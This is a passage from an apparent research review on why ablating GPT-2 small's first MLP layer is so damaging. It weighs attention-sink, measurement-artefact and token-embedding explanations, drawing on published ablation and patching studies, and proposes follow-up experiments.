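| Raw position-vector directions swapped in MLP0's output | 0.557 |
| Token embedding at position 0 set to zero | 0.561 |
| All MLPs skipped | 0.283 |
| All position vectors removed | 0.099 |
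| Key weights for the three extreme coordinates set to zero | 0.367 |
| Key weights for three random coordinates set to zero | 0.563 |

The attention sink at position 0 barely depends on which token is there. Erasing the token's embedding changes nothing, but replacing position 0's position vector with position 1's removes the sink. That replacement changes the input to the whole model, including attention block 0, so the result can't establish that MLP0 is involved.

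The best evidence for MLP0's involvement comes from swapping EPE directions. Ran-Milo and colleagues took the part of MLP0's output at position 0 that points along EPE₀ and replaced it with a vector of the same length along EPE₁. They made the opposite change at position 1. Everything upstream stayed the same, yet attention to position 0 fell to the level expected if attention were spread equally across positions.

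The swap of raw position vectors was meant to show that later layers use the processed signal rather than the original one. It is a weaker control than it seems because it also edits MLP0's output. If that output has only a small component along the raw position vector, the swap changes very little, and the attention sink would survive whether or not later layers use the raw vector. A stronger test would swap the raw vectors that bypass MLP0 in the residual stream.

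Skipping all twelve MLPs halves the sink, but this doesn't isolate the effect of MLP0. Ran-Milo and colleagues skipped them all because later MLPs process position vectors in a similar way, though more weakly. Even without any MLPs, attention to position 0 was about eight times what it would be if attention were spread equally, so it is uncertain whether ablating MLP0 alone would abolish the sink or only weaken it.

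Dial followed coordinate 447 through GPT-2 small and found that the MLP in layer 2 (MLP2), not MLP0, drives its rise to about 3,000. This is compatible with the mechanism Ran-Milo and colleagues describe, because they identify extreme coordinates relative to the rest of EPE₀, so the values needn't be in the thousands. MLP0 may mark position 0 with a moderately large signal that MLP2 then amplifies. The EPE swap is consistent with this, since all the heads it affected come after MLP2, but nobody has shown that MLP2's response depends on MLP0. Recording MLP2's output during the swap would show whether it does.

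Other models show a similar division of labour. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that early attention blocks turn the first token's vector towards a particular direction, and a feed-forward block then amplifies whatever lies along it. The first token stands out because it can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. *How Attention Sinks Emerge in Large Language Models* (2026) also traces the sink to this asymmetry and finds that two layers are enough to distinguish the first position and give it a fixed, very long vector. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), sinks consistently appear in the layers after massive activations begin.

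GPT-2 evidently relies more on its position vectors. When Ran-Milo and colleagues replaced the first one, the sink disappeared, even though the token at position 0 could still attend only to itself. They point out that other models form sinks without query biases, without position vectors or even without MLPs. So sinks may be common because they are useful, but MLP0 may help form them only in GPT-2 and similar models.

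### A sink without a very long vector

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed LayerNorm from all four GPT-2 models. They replaced its changing denominator with a fixed number, one LayerNorm at a time, and fine-tuned the model as they went. The resulting models predicted text nearly as well as the originals. For GPT-2 Medium, the loss on a filtered version of the Pile rose from 2.539 to 2.635.

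The first token's vector changed far more. In the original GPT-2 Medium, its length rises from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, but in the version without LayerNorm it stays between roughly 300 and 500 throughout, much like the vectors at other positions. Baroni and colleagues trained with a penalty on differences in scale between positions, which could have caused this, but they saw the same change in runs without it.

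The sink mostly survived. Baroni and colleagues found that the share of heads in which the first token attracts at least 30 percent of the attention fell from 55.3 to 45.3 percent. A sink therefore doesn't require an exceptionally long vector, although fine-tuning may have taught the model to produce a sink in a new way. Baroni and colleagues didn't examine MLP0's role in the sink.

Dial reached a similar result by training a GPT-2 model in which a learned vector replaces the residual stream at the first position after each MLP. The stream's entries at that position stayed between −3 and 3, but heads still gave the position substantial attention. LayerNorm can explain this, because a vector with a few entries much larger than the rest has nearly the same direction whether those entries are 3 or 3,000.

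Sun and colleagues removed the need for a sink position. They trained a small GPT-2 whose heads each had an extra learned key and value, separate from any token in the text. Most attention went to these extra keys, and massive activations never developed. The model did as well on held-out text as a standard GPT-2 trained the same way. GPT-2 seems to benefit from having a place to put unused attention, but that place doesn't have to be the first token.

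### How much of the damage could come from losing the sink?

None of these experiments measures how much worse GPT-2 predicts text when MLP0 no longer helps make the sink. Ran-Milo and colleagues measured attention, not loss, and say they don't explain what the sink is for.

The closest evidence on the effect of removing this preparation comes from LLaMA2. Sun and colleagues set a handful of massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear. In LLaMA2-13B, this raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729 (a rise in loss from about 1.6 to 8.7). Setting the same activations to their average values did no harm, and neither did zeroing an equal number of typical activations. So a model can depend heavily on a constant at one position, though some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input that zeroing creates rather than from losing the constant.

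If GPT-2 is similar, losing the sink could explain part of the severe damage that Lad and colleagues saw when they zeroed the whole first layer. It can't explain the reversal that Wang and colleagues found on the name task. Their knockout replaced MLP0's output with its average over sentences with the same template. If that template opens with a fixed word such as "When", the first position is identical in every sentence, because it can't receive information from later words. The average there equals MLP0's normal output, so the knockout left MLP0's contribution to the sink intact.

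Layer 2 also gives us reason to doubt this view. If MLP2 produces most of the massive activation, deleting layer 2 should disrupt the sink too, yet Lad and colleagues found catastrophic damage only when they deleted the first layer. Losing the sink may not be catastrophic in GPT-2, or enough of it may survive without layer 2. Measuring attention to position 0 after deleting layer 2 would help distinguish these possibilities.

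A direct test would zero MLP0's output at every position except the first and compare the loss with that from zeroing it everywhere. If keeping the first position's output prevented most of the increase in loss, the attention sink would be the main reason for MLP0's large effect on ordinary text. If the loss stayed almost as high, MLP0's effect on the other tokens would be enough to explain it. A third run would zero MLP0 only at the first position to measure how much the loss rises when MLP0 still processes every other token normally. The two partial effects might not add up to the full effect, because a later head may fail only when both the sink and the other tokens are disturbed.

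No published study appears to have made this comparison. It would need to replace MLP0's output with zeros or with an average over all positions. MLP0's output at position 0 varies little with the token, so a separate average for each position would largely preserve it, and the first two runs would hardly differ.

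## Fourth view: the way importance is measured enlarges the effect

According to the fourth view, MLP0's computation may be fairly ordinary, and the methods researchers use to measure importance make it look exceptional. The earlier views instead explain the damage by what MLP0 does. MLP0 runs before almost everything else, so removing its output gives later blocks inputs unlike any they had in training. Later components can compensate for one another, but perhaps not for MLP0. The result of a patching experiment also depends on which two texts the researcher compares. Most of the evidence comes from general work on ablation and patching, so its relevance to MLP0 has to be inferred.

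### Position in the network

In GPT-2 small, 132 attention heads and 11 MLPs run after MLP0. Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* describes the model as a graph with a separate connection for each use of a component's output. Each head counts three times because it uses the residual stream separately for its queries, keys and values. MLP0 therefore has 132 × 3 + 11 + 1 = 408 outgoing connections, including one to the final scores, which is the only one MLP11 has. The same computation could have a much larger total effect at the start of the network than at the end, because removing it would affect more components.

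However, MLP1 has 371 connections, only 9 percent fewer than MLP0, and MLP5 still has 223. If position were the main cause, the effect of deleting a layer should decline gradually with depth. Instead, deleting MLP0 is catastrophic, while deleting MLP1 usually does little. Errors may also grow as they pass through the network, but an error from MLP0 passes through only one more layer than an error from MLP1.

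After MLP0 has run, the token embedding reaches later components through the same 408 connections as MLP0's output. McDougall and colleagues cut all 408 when they subtracted the embedding after layer 0, and the loss didn't rise. Position can help explain why MLP0 matters more than the last MLPs, but it explains almost none of the gap between MLP0 and MLP1.

### What LayerNorm does when a large vector disappears

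When an ablation removes a large vector from the stream, LayerNorm scales up the rest, and this rescaling should be greatest near the start. The stream that enters layer 1 contains only the embedding, the position vector and the outputs of two blocks. In GPT-2, the stream's length then grows exponentially with depth. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) credits this finding to Heimersheim and Turner and confirms it. A vector of a given length is therefore a larger share of the stream in layer 1 than in layer 10.

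An example with invented lengths shows how much this could matter. Suppose the stream after layer 0 is r + m, where m is MLP0's output and has length 12, and r is everything else and has length 5. If r and m are at right angles and the entries of each average zero, the stream's length is √(25 + 144) = 13. Apart from its learned gain and bias, LayerNorm rescales the stream to a length of √768 ≈ 27.7, whatever its original length, so it normally multiplies r by 27.7/13 ≈ 2.1. If zero ablation removes m, LayerNorm multiplies r by 27.7/5 ≈ 5.5, which is 2.6 times as much.

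Attention scores magnify the change because they are products of vectors from two positions. If r is 2.6 times its usual size at both positions, any part of a score that depends only on r grows by a factor of 2.6², or 6.8. For example, a head in layer 1 might give one position a score of 1 and nineteen others a score of 0, based only on r. It would normally put 13 percent of its attention on the position that scored 1. After the ablation it would put 98 percent there, although r contains the same information as before.

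Other replacements change the scale less. Suppose m consists of a constant part of length 9.6 and a perpendicular part of length 7.2 whose direction varies with the token. Mean ablation keeps only the constant part, while resample ablation keeps it and adds the varying part from another token.

| In place of MLP0's output | Length of the stream | Size of r after LayerNorm, relative to normal | Attention on the favoured position |
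|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 13.0 | 1.0 | 13% |
| Zeros | 5.0 | 2.6 | 98% |
| Its average | 10.8 | 1.2 | 18% |
| Its output on another text | 13.0 | 1.0 | 13% |

How closely GPT-2 resembles this depends on the lengths of the embedding and MLP0's output, and on the angle between them. No published measurement seems to compare the two, although anyone could compute them from the public weights. In Balogh's linear fit, the part of MLP0's output that the linear map missed had an average length of 10.9, so the whole output is probably at least about that long. Whether that is large depends on the rest of the stream.

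The lengths also affect how we should interpret McDougall and colleagues' deletion of the embedding. In the example, removing r instead of m shortens the stream only from 13 to 12, and LayerNorm enlarges what remains by 8 percent. If MLP0's output is much longer than the embedding, deleting the embedding would hardly disturb the later blocks, while deleting MLP0's output would disturb them badly. So the harmlessness of deleting the embedding doesn't show that GPT-2 tolerates this kind of disturbance.

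Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the rescaling after ablating one late head in Pythia-160M. Among the 2 percent of tokens on which the head directly contributed most, the final LayerNorm's denominator fell on 100 percent under zero ablation, 98.75 percent under mean ablation and 90.66 percent under resample ablation. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the LayerNorm denominators at their normal values.

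Zeroing MLP0 while holding the LayerNorm denominators fixed would show directly how much of the damage comes from rescaling. A second check would be to zero MLP0 in the GPT-2 models that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, since their denominators never change. However, the fine-tuning may also have changed what MLP0 does.

Zeroing can also do harm for reasons unrelated to overall scale. Conjecture's *basic facts about language model internals* describes a few dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream with extreme values that persist across blocks and tokens. Setting these dimensions to zero has an outsized effect on the loss, and Conjecture doesn't know why. If MLP0 helps to set those values, zeroing its output would remove a constant that later blocks normally receive.

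Disturbances of this kind could plausibly explain much of the severe damage that Lad and colleagues saw when they zeroed the first layer. They explain the effect on the name task less well, because the template averages should have left the scale and any constants mostly intact.

### The constant that does least damage

Replacing an output with its average can still mislead later components. Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can worsen a model's performance. Deletion removes information that later components need. Spoofing gives them false information, so the model processes the text as if it were a different text, or one unlike any in its training data.

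They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and depends on one component to tell them apart. Without that component, it can do no better than giving each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If an experimenter instead inserts the component's output for the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong answer, and the loss is infinite. The component supplies the same information in both cases, but the second measurement makes it look infinitely more important.

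To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant that does least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of KL(M(x), M(x, a)) over texts x

Here M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M(x, a) is its prediction with a in place of the component's output, and KL is the divergence between them. The best constant is found by starting from the component's average output and adjusting it by gradient descent. The constant is the same for every text, so it carries no information about any particular one. No other replacement that ignores the text can do less damage, because a replacement chosen at random does the average damage of the constants it is drawn from, which can't be less than the damage from the best of them. Any extra damage from zeros, averages or resampled outputs must therefore come from spoofing.

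The methods were compared on the name task, using the 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small. Each component's effect is the KL divergence caused by ablating it.

| Replacement | Average effect of a component | Optimal effect as a share of this one, for the median component |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Output on another text | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Average output | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% |

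For the median component, then, two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation, and almost nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation, is spoofing.

These summary figures put an upper limit on MLP0's effect, though they don't report it separately. KL divergence can't be negative, so if the average of 0.0035 covers all 156 components, their effects add up to about 0.55, and MLP0's effect can't be larger than that. So a well-chosen replacement for MLP0 doesn't reduce GPT-2 small to random guessing on this task.

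A divergence limit of 0.55 is compatible with MLP0 being essential for telling the two names apart. The normal logit difference of 3.56 splits the probability between the names about 97 to 3. If a model gave all its probability to the two names and then could no longer tell them apart, the divergence would be about 0.57. GPT-2 gives some of its probability to other words, so the same failure would produce a smaller divergence, which could be within the limit.

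The optimal constant reduces the median component's effect to 33 percent of its size under mean ablation, but it reduces the average effect to 9 percent. A few components with large effects dominate the average, so some of the largest effects must have shrunk far more than the typical one. MLP0 is a likely candidate, since Wang and colleagues found that no other single MLP did nearly as much damage when ablated. This evidence is indirect, but I would not expect better quantitative evidence for the fourth view without a direct measurement.

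Spoofing may also help explain why the score on the name task fell below 0. The average over other names may have given the later heads misleading information. Alternatively, the heads that favour a repeated name may have kept working while those that suppress it failed. Repeating the knockout with the optimal constant would help separate these possibilities. A score near 0 would suggest that the average caused the negative score.

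### Later components that compensate for one another

Self-repair can shrink the effects of the later components that researchers compare with MLP0, but it doesn't enlarge MLP0's own effect.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family, using prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For every attention block and MLP, they compared its direct and total effects on the score of the model's top answer, using resample ablation with 15 other prompts.

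In most layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later blocks. But after the researchers ablated one attention block, a later attention block contributed more than usual, and late MLPs that normally lowered the answer's score lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, so this self-repair can develop even when no parts are removed during training.

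Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single attention heads, general text and several models, including GPT-2 small, Medium and Large. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the tokens where they contributed most, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token.

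Part of this repair is a side effect of LayerNorm. Ablating a head tends to shorten the final stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and enlarges the logits that remain. If the correct token's logit is 10, a 2 percent enlargement adds 0.2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough. Some neurons in later MLPs also contribute to the repair. If a head adds 1 to a logit and these neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the neurons stop subtracting 0.7.

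The formula can also give a negative result. Rushing and Nanda label this region of their graph "Early-Layer Breakage". When a head has a positive direct effect but negative self-repair, they attribute the difference to the ablation making later components perform worse. They don't investigate this further, and they measure heads, not MLPs.

In the earlier invented example of components E and L, zeroing E removed a direct effect of 0.1 but lowered the logit difference by 6.1. The same formula gives −6.1 + 0.1 = −6.0, which is E's indirect effect with the sign reversed. Breakage therefore means a large indirect effect. The number is the same whether L lacked information it needed or received an abnormal input, so finding breakage after an early ablation doesn't favour the fourth view over the others.

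The name task gives a rough idea of how much self-repair could matter. Knocking out MLPs 1 to 11 together lowered the logit difference by about 4.7, and knocking out MLP0 alone lowered it by a similar amount. If the eleven MLPs contributed equally to the drop, each would account for about 0.4. Without compensation, a typical later MLP might therefore look much more important than it does in single knockouts, but still only about a tenth as important as MLP0. This estimate is crude because effects don't simply add up, and some heads may have compensated even when all eleven MLPs were missing.

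### Two prompts with the same word

The fourth argument is that patching measures only the effect of what differs between two texts, so a component can be indispensable and still have a patching effect of zero. If MLP0's output depended only on the current token, it would be identical in two texts with the same token at that position. Copying it from one text to the other would then change nothing, even though zeroing it could ruin the prediction.

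Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) provide an example in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, which studies words with two unrelated meanings, such as "bear" in "the grizzly bear" and "she couldn't bear". For GPT-2 small, they found 66 usable pairs of sentences with such a word at the same position in both. They copied the state at that word from one sentence into the other, after one layer at a time, and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the source sentence.

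| Layers | Share of the top ten tokens that matched |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0.34 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.77 to 0.79 |
| 9 to 11 | 0.96 to 0.97 |

The early figure may reflect no effect, because the two sentences could share almost 40 percent of their top ten tokens under the selection rules before any patching.

The contrast almost guarantees this pattern, so the pattern doesn't show that early layers hardly matter. Both sentences have the same word at the same position, so their streams start out identical there. They can differ only in what attention has brought from other words and in how the MLPs have responded to it. That difference is small in the early layers, however much the model depends on recognising the word.

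Scott and colleagues also patched the whole residual stream rather than the output of an MLP, which partly explains why the late effects are large. After the last layer, the residual stream at a position fully determines the next-token prediction there, so copying it also copies the prediction. They report results only for groups of layers, so they give no value for layer 0 alone or for MLP0.

The same study shows how much the method matters. When Scott and colleagues zeroed the stream at a single layer, the first half of GPT-2 small looked critical. Zeroing there removed nearly all the later difference between a word's two meanings, while zeroing in the last layers removed only about a tenth. They never zeroed layers 0 and 1 in this test, to avoid disrupting information from the embeddings.

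This argument can explain why MLP0 looks crucial when two prompts differ in a single token, as in the greater-than task, and unimportant when they have the same token there. However, it can't explain the damage from zeroing MLP0 on ordinary text, where there is no second prompt.

### Noise or another word

Even when two prompts differ in the relevant word, the result depends on how the researcher changes it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a factual prompt for GPT-2 XL. They either added random noise to the subject's embeddings, as Meng and colleagues had done, or replaced the subject with a similar one, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

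The experiment used 145 pairs of prompts and restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLPs at a time, at the subject's last token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when noise was added to the subject, but the peak was barely visible when the subject was replaced with another. Across different numbers of restored MLPs, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. Noise doesn't always exaggerate the effect, though. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, replacing tokens gave the sharper result.

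Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in states that never occur in normal use. Their evidence includes a head in layer 0 of GPT-2 small that normally helps with the name task by detecting the repeated name. With noise, the head appeared to hurt performance, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. MLP0's output is probably abnormal too, since it receives the same noisy embeddings. They recommend replacing tokens instead, so that the corrupted prompt is still an ordinary sentence.

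Zhang and Nanda mention MLP0 in this study only in a footnote. They attribute the large effects in the first three layers to MLP0, which they say has a significant influence on GPT-2's outputs "regardless of the task". They cite earlier work for this claim and give no value for MLP0 itself. They restored five MLPs at a time, and the groups centred on layers 0, 1 and 2 were the only ones that included MLP0. This fits their explanation, but the neighbouring MLPs could also have contributed.

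Li and Janson tried a third kind of corruption on GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with a constant chosen to do little damage. Noise had given most components a small positive effect, whereas the constant gave a few components large effects and most almost none. With the constant, restoring attention blocks 30 to 34 at the last token of the prompt recovered 42.6 percent of the lost probability, compared with at most 20.2 percent for any such group with noise. So a better-chosen replacement can show that a few components matter more than noise suggested, even as it makes most look less important.

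### What a measurement artefact can't explain

The main reply to the fourth view is that particular heads depend on which token MLP0's output represents, which shouldn't matter if the output were important only because removing it disrupted LayerNorm. McDougall and colleagues could use the model's weights and MLP0's output for each token to predict which tokens head L10H7 suppresses. The study of L1H5 likewise used the embedding plus MLP0's output to reproduce that head's bias toward related words. Neither calculation removes anything from a running model, so off-distribution damage can't explain either result.

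Patching with a replaced subject supports the same reply. When "The Colosseum" replaces "The Eiffel Tower", the corrupted run processes an ordinary sentence, so there is no missing vector or unusual scale to repair. If restoring the early MLP outputs still moves the answer towards "Paris", those outputs must carry information about the Eiffel Tower. Patching MLP0 alone would make this evidence much stronger, because it would exclude the contribution of the neighbouring layers.

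The reply shows that GPT-2 uses what MLP0 writes, but not that losing this information causes most of the measured damage. Zeroing MLP0 may both remove information about a token's identity that some heads need and give every later block an input on the wrong scale. Optimal ablation could separate these effects. For each of the 12 MLPs, one would replace the output at every position except the first with the constant that minimizes loss on ordinary text, then compare the rise in loss with the rise under zero and mean ablation. If ablating MLP0 still raised the loss far more than ablating MLP1, MLP0's importance would come from the information it supplies. If that difference mostly disappeared, the fourth view would explain most of why MLP0 looked exceptional.

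## Does the first MLP use context, or only the current token?

If MLP0 only completes the embedding, you could replace it with a precomputed table that stores one vector for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Looking up the current token's vector at every position would let the model predict text about as well as before. If MLP0 recognises phrases, no such table can replace it. The first two views disagree most sharply on this point. The attention-sink view is compatible with either answer, since the sink depends on position and hardly at all on the words.

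GPT-2's architecture lets the first MLP (MLP0) use context but doesn't require it to. Apart from LayerNorm, MLP0's input is the sum of the token embedding, the position vector and the output of attention block 0. Only the attention output can carry information about other tokens, and MLP0 may respond to it strongly, weakly or only rarely. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) describes how the first MLP in GPT-J never receives the output of the first attention block. The same is true of Pythia.

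### Removing attention block 0

The evidence that MLP0 uses only the current token comes from cases where attention block 0 didn't matter. Head L1H5 attended to related words as usual after the block was mean-ablated. MLP0 had no context in that run, so the head evidently didn't need whatever context normally adds to MLP0's output. In the greater-than task, MLP0 passed on the start year without relying on any head in attention block 0. But neither case is a good test of whether MLP0 uses context to recognize phrases, because one involved a shuffled list of words and the other a two-digit number.

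The first attention block matters a great deal on ordinary text. In *First Attentions Last*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2025) removed the attention block from one layer of GPT-2 at a time and measured perplexity on encyclopedia articles, news and books. Removing the first block raised perplexity far more than removing any later one, and the same happened in GPT-2 models with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. This seems to conflict with Nanda's impression that GPT-2 doesn't use attention block 0 for much.

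Kim and colleagues don't specify which weights they used for the tests at the two larger sizes. They could have used OpenAI's released models or the GPT-2 models of both sizes that they trained themselves to compare with a new design meant to speed up training. If they used their own, the result concerns GPT-2's architecture and not the models OpenAI released. For their main analysis, they say they used a pretrained GPT-2, but they list it as the 117-million-parameter version and name the download as "gpt2-large", which is the 774-million one.

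They repeated the test on three Llama models and give the perplexities:

| Model | Intact | First attention block removed | One later block removed (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 7.39 | 34.37 | 4.37 |
| CodeLLaMA-34B | 1.80 | 4.56 | 1.81 |
| LLaMA3.2-11B-Vision | 25.12 | 40.94 | 24.75 |

The average of 4.37 looks wrong, because it would mean that deleting a typical attention block from Llama2-7B makes the model much better. Perhaps that column was measured on different text. Removing the first block raises the loss by about 1.5 compared with the intact model, and that comparison doesn't depend on the average.

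So attention block 0 is important, but the damage need not pass through MLP0. The block's output also stays in the residual stream, where every later block can use it directly. In the name task, for example, two heads of attention block 0 help detect the repeated name. Separating the two routes would take more runs:

| Run | MLP0 receives | Stream after layer 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | e + p + a | e + p + a + MLP0(e + p + a) |
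| Attention block 0 removed | e + p | e + p + MLP0(e + p) |
| Only the link to MLP0 cut | e + p | e + p + a + MLP0(e + p) |
| Only the route around MLP0 cut | e + p + a | e + p + MLP0(e + p + a) |

Kim and colleagues did the second run. If the third run did nearly as much damage as the second, MLP0's use of a would account for most of the block's importance. If it did almost no damage, MLP0 could work from the token and its position alone.

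The closest experiment by Kim and colleagues cut the link between attention and MLP in every layer at once, while leaving each attention block's output in the residual stream. In GPT-2 this did a lot of harm, but much less than removing all the attention blocks. In Llama2-7B, perplexity rose from 7.39 to 892, compared with 5,340 when all attention was removed. These figures don't show how much of the damage came from cutting the link in layer 0. Kim and colleagues argue that an MLP can often do without the latest attention output because the stream already contains the output of earlier attention blocks. That argument doesn't apply to MLP0, because there are no attention blocks before layer 0.

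They also trained 774-million-parameter models with some links missing from the start. A model with no link in any layer reached a perplexity of 17.80, against 17.75 for the standard design, but its average score on a set of language-understanding tests was lower (45.9 against 48.5). A model that kept only the link in layer 0 reached 17.98. Each model was trained only once, so small differences between these figures mean little. Still, the results suggest that a GPT-2-sized model can learn to predict text well with a first MLP that never receives context. They don't show what GPT-2 itself learned, because its later layers developed alongside an MLP0 that could use context.

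Even a large effect from cutting the link to MLP0 would be ambiguous, for two reasons. First, a also contains information about the current token, because each head in attention block 0 can attend to the current position as well as earlier ones. Removing a therefore also removes information that a token-only table could have held. Second, leaving a block out amounts to zero ablation, which can do extra damage through LayerNorm, especially in layer 0, where the residual stream has a small norm.

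Other evidence from Kim and colleagues has the same problem. They measured the gradient of the loss with respect to each attention block's output, which estimates how much a small change to that output would change the loss. In Llama2-7B, the gradient was 5.9 times as large for the first block as for the average later one. A change of fixed size is a larger fraction of a short vector than of a long one, so the first block would probably have a large gradient even if its contents were unremarkable.

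Early attention also matters in models whose first block has not been identified as special. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) replaced the states of all earlier tokens with random vectors after a chosen layer in four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. This could reduce accuracy to chance in the lower layers, but often made little difference in the top 30 percent. Models like these seem to collect information from other tokens early and process it later. Removing attention block 0 from GPT-2 could be harmful for the same reason, without MLP0 playing any special part.

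### Does the first MLP join the pieces of a word?

Attention block 0 seems to give MLP0 the information about neighbouring tokens that a phrase detector would need. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues analysed that block in the 12-layer GPT-2 using only its weights. They separated the contributions of token embeddings and position vectors to the attention calculation, and found that the block has learned to attend to nearby tokens. They point out that this explains only part of detokenization, because joining tokens requires attending to the previous token selectively. A word that is already a single token has nothing to join. The analysis covers only the attention block, not what MLP0 does with its output.

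An experiment on other models gets closer to an answer. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took words that have their own token and fed them to the model in two pieces, such as "po" and "or" for "poor". They measured success as the cosine similarity, near the end of the model, between the state at the last piece and the state for the whole-word token. In Llama2-7B, the similarity was 0.91 for "poor" but only 0.48 for "error", split into "err" and "or", so the model had largely failed to combine those two pieces into the word.

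They then ran the model on "err" and "or" but replaced one block's output at "or" with the same block's output from the "poor" run. Both runs have the same token at that position, so replacing an MLP's output can change the result only if that output depends on context.

Across 6,409 such pairs, copying the output of either block in layer 0 had no effect. The first block to have an effect was the attention block in layer 1, which moved the result 53 percent of the way to the successful word. The largest effect for an MLP was 28 percent, in layer 2. Like GPT-2's, Llama2-7B's first MLP runs after an attention block, but for these words its output behaves as if it depended only on the current token.

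Zeroing the first MLP's output still did damage comparable to zeroing the output of the MLP in layer 1 at the last piece, which lowered the average similarity from 0.95 to 0.78. A first MLP can thus be needed for joining tokens without joining them itself. It may convert each token into a form that the next layer can combine, as we would expect under the first view, though zero ablation could also have done some of the damage by disturbing the input to later blocks.

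GPT-2 may work differently. Busigin and Pinter found that the number of layers needed for this joining depends on how a model represents position. Across twelve models, those using rotary encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between two tokens, completed 80 percent of the joining within 1 to 5 layers. Models with learned position vectors, which GPT-2 also uses, took 5 to 10. Busigin and Pinter suggest that these models must first identify the previous token, but haven't tested this. If GPT-2 follows the pattern, MLP0 could at most begin the joining.

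The experiment leaves out words that have no single token, such as rare names, because there would be nothing to compare the result with. A memory of phrases would be most useful for those words. Repeating the copying test on GPT-2 small with MLP0's output alone would still be informative, since any effect would show that this output contains context that later blocks use.

### How well the token-only output predicts a real head

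The token-only effective embedding mᵢ predicted well which tokens head L10H7 would suppress. In an appendix, McDougall and colleagues found that mᵢ was noticeably worse at accounting for where the head attends on real text.

They took the 5 percent of predictions for which L10H7 was most useful and, in each text, the two tokens it attended to most, excluding the starting marker. The head's key at each of these positions depends on the residual stream there. They replaced that input with its projection onto mᵢ, keeping only the part along the token's effective embedding, and recomputed the attention. They then repeated the test with a different direction, which they call the context-free residual state. To obtain it, they ran the model while blocking attention to every token except the current one and the starting marker, and recorded the residual stream just before L10H7.

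| What the key input keeps | Median change in attention |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0 |
| The part along the effective embedding | −0.09 |
| The part along the context-free state | −0.06 |

Attention to these tokens averaged 0.21, so a drop of 0.09 is substantial, and for a quarter of them the drop was at least 0.19. McDougall and colleagues conclude that the effective embedding does not faithfully capture the head's attention. The underlying scores change more modestly. If all other scores stay the same, a token's score has to fall by about 0.67 for its attention to drop from 0.21 to 0.12, and by about 0.41 for its attention to drop to 0.15.

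About a third of the median drop disappears when the context-free state is used, so some of what mᵢ lacks doesn't come from other words. The context-free state includes the original embedding, the position vector, what attention heads copy from the current token, and whatever the MLPs in layers 1 to 9 compute from these.

The test can't show how much of the remaining 0.06, if any, comes from context in MLP0's output. By layer 10 the stream contains the outputs of 20 blocks, and any of them could have added context that L10H7 uses. Context could also affect the key without supplying a phrase. For instance, a later layer might add the information that a name has already occurred, which would be useful to a head that suppresses repetition.

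The choice of tokens probably widens the gap too. McDougall and colleagues selected the positions that received the most attention, so they likely picked cases where context happened to raise the score. Removing the context would then lower attention more often than for randomly chosen tokens. A projection also keeps only one direction, so it can discard useful information about the token itself if later layers don't always process that token the same way.

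The gap does rule out the strongest version of the first view, that mᵢ is the only information L10H7 needs about an earlier word. Replacing only MLP0's term in the key input with mᵢ would test whether context inside MLP0 matters to this head, because the attention would then change only if MLP0's real output differed from mᵢ in a way the head uses.

### Replacing the first MLP with a table

A more general test would do the same for the whole model. The first step would be to run GPT-2 on a large corpus and, for each token i, compute Tᵢ, the average of MLP0's output over every position where the token occurs. The second would be to run the model on new text, replace MLP0's output with Tᵢ wherever token i appears, and let all later blocks recompute.

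Tᵢ is a better choice than mᵢ. Computing mᵢ means running MLP0 on an embedding with no position vector or attention output, which never happens in normal use. Tᵢ comes from real inputs, so it includes the usual contribution of attention block 0, including whatever that block copies from the current token. The table of Tᵢ vectors is also closer to MLP0's real output, in average squared distance, than any other table with one vector per token.

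The result needs a baseline. Let L be the normal loss, L_table the loss with the table, and L_constant the loss when every position receives the same average vector. The share of MLP0's effect that the table restores is

(L_constant − L_table) / (L_constant − L)

In a hypothetical case where the loss is 3.0 with the original MLP, 3.4 with the table and 7.0 with the constant, the constant raises the loss by 4.0 and the table recovers 3.6 of that, or 90 percent. This share should be close to 100 percent if the first view is right, and much lower if the second is.

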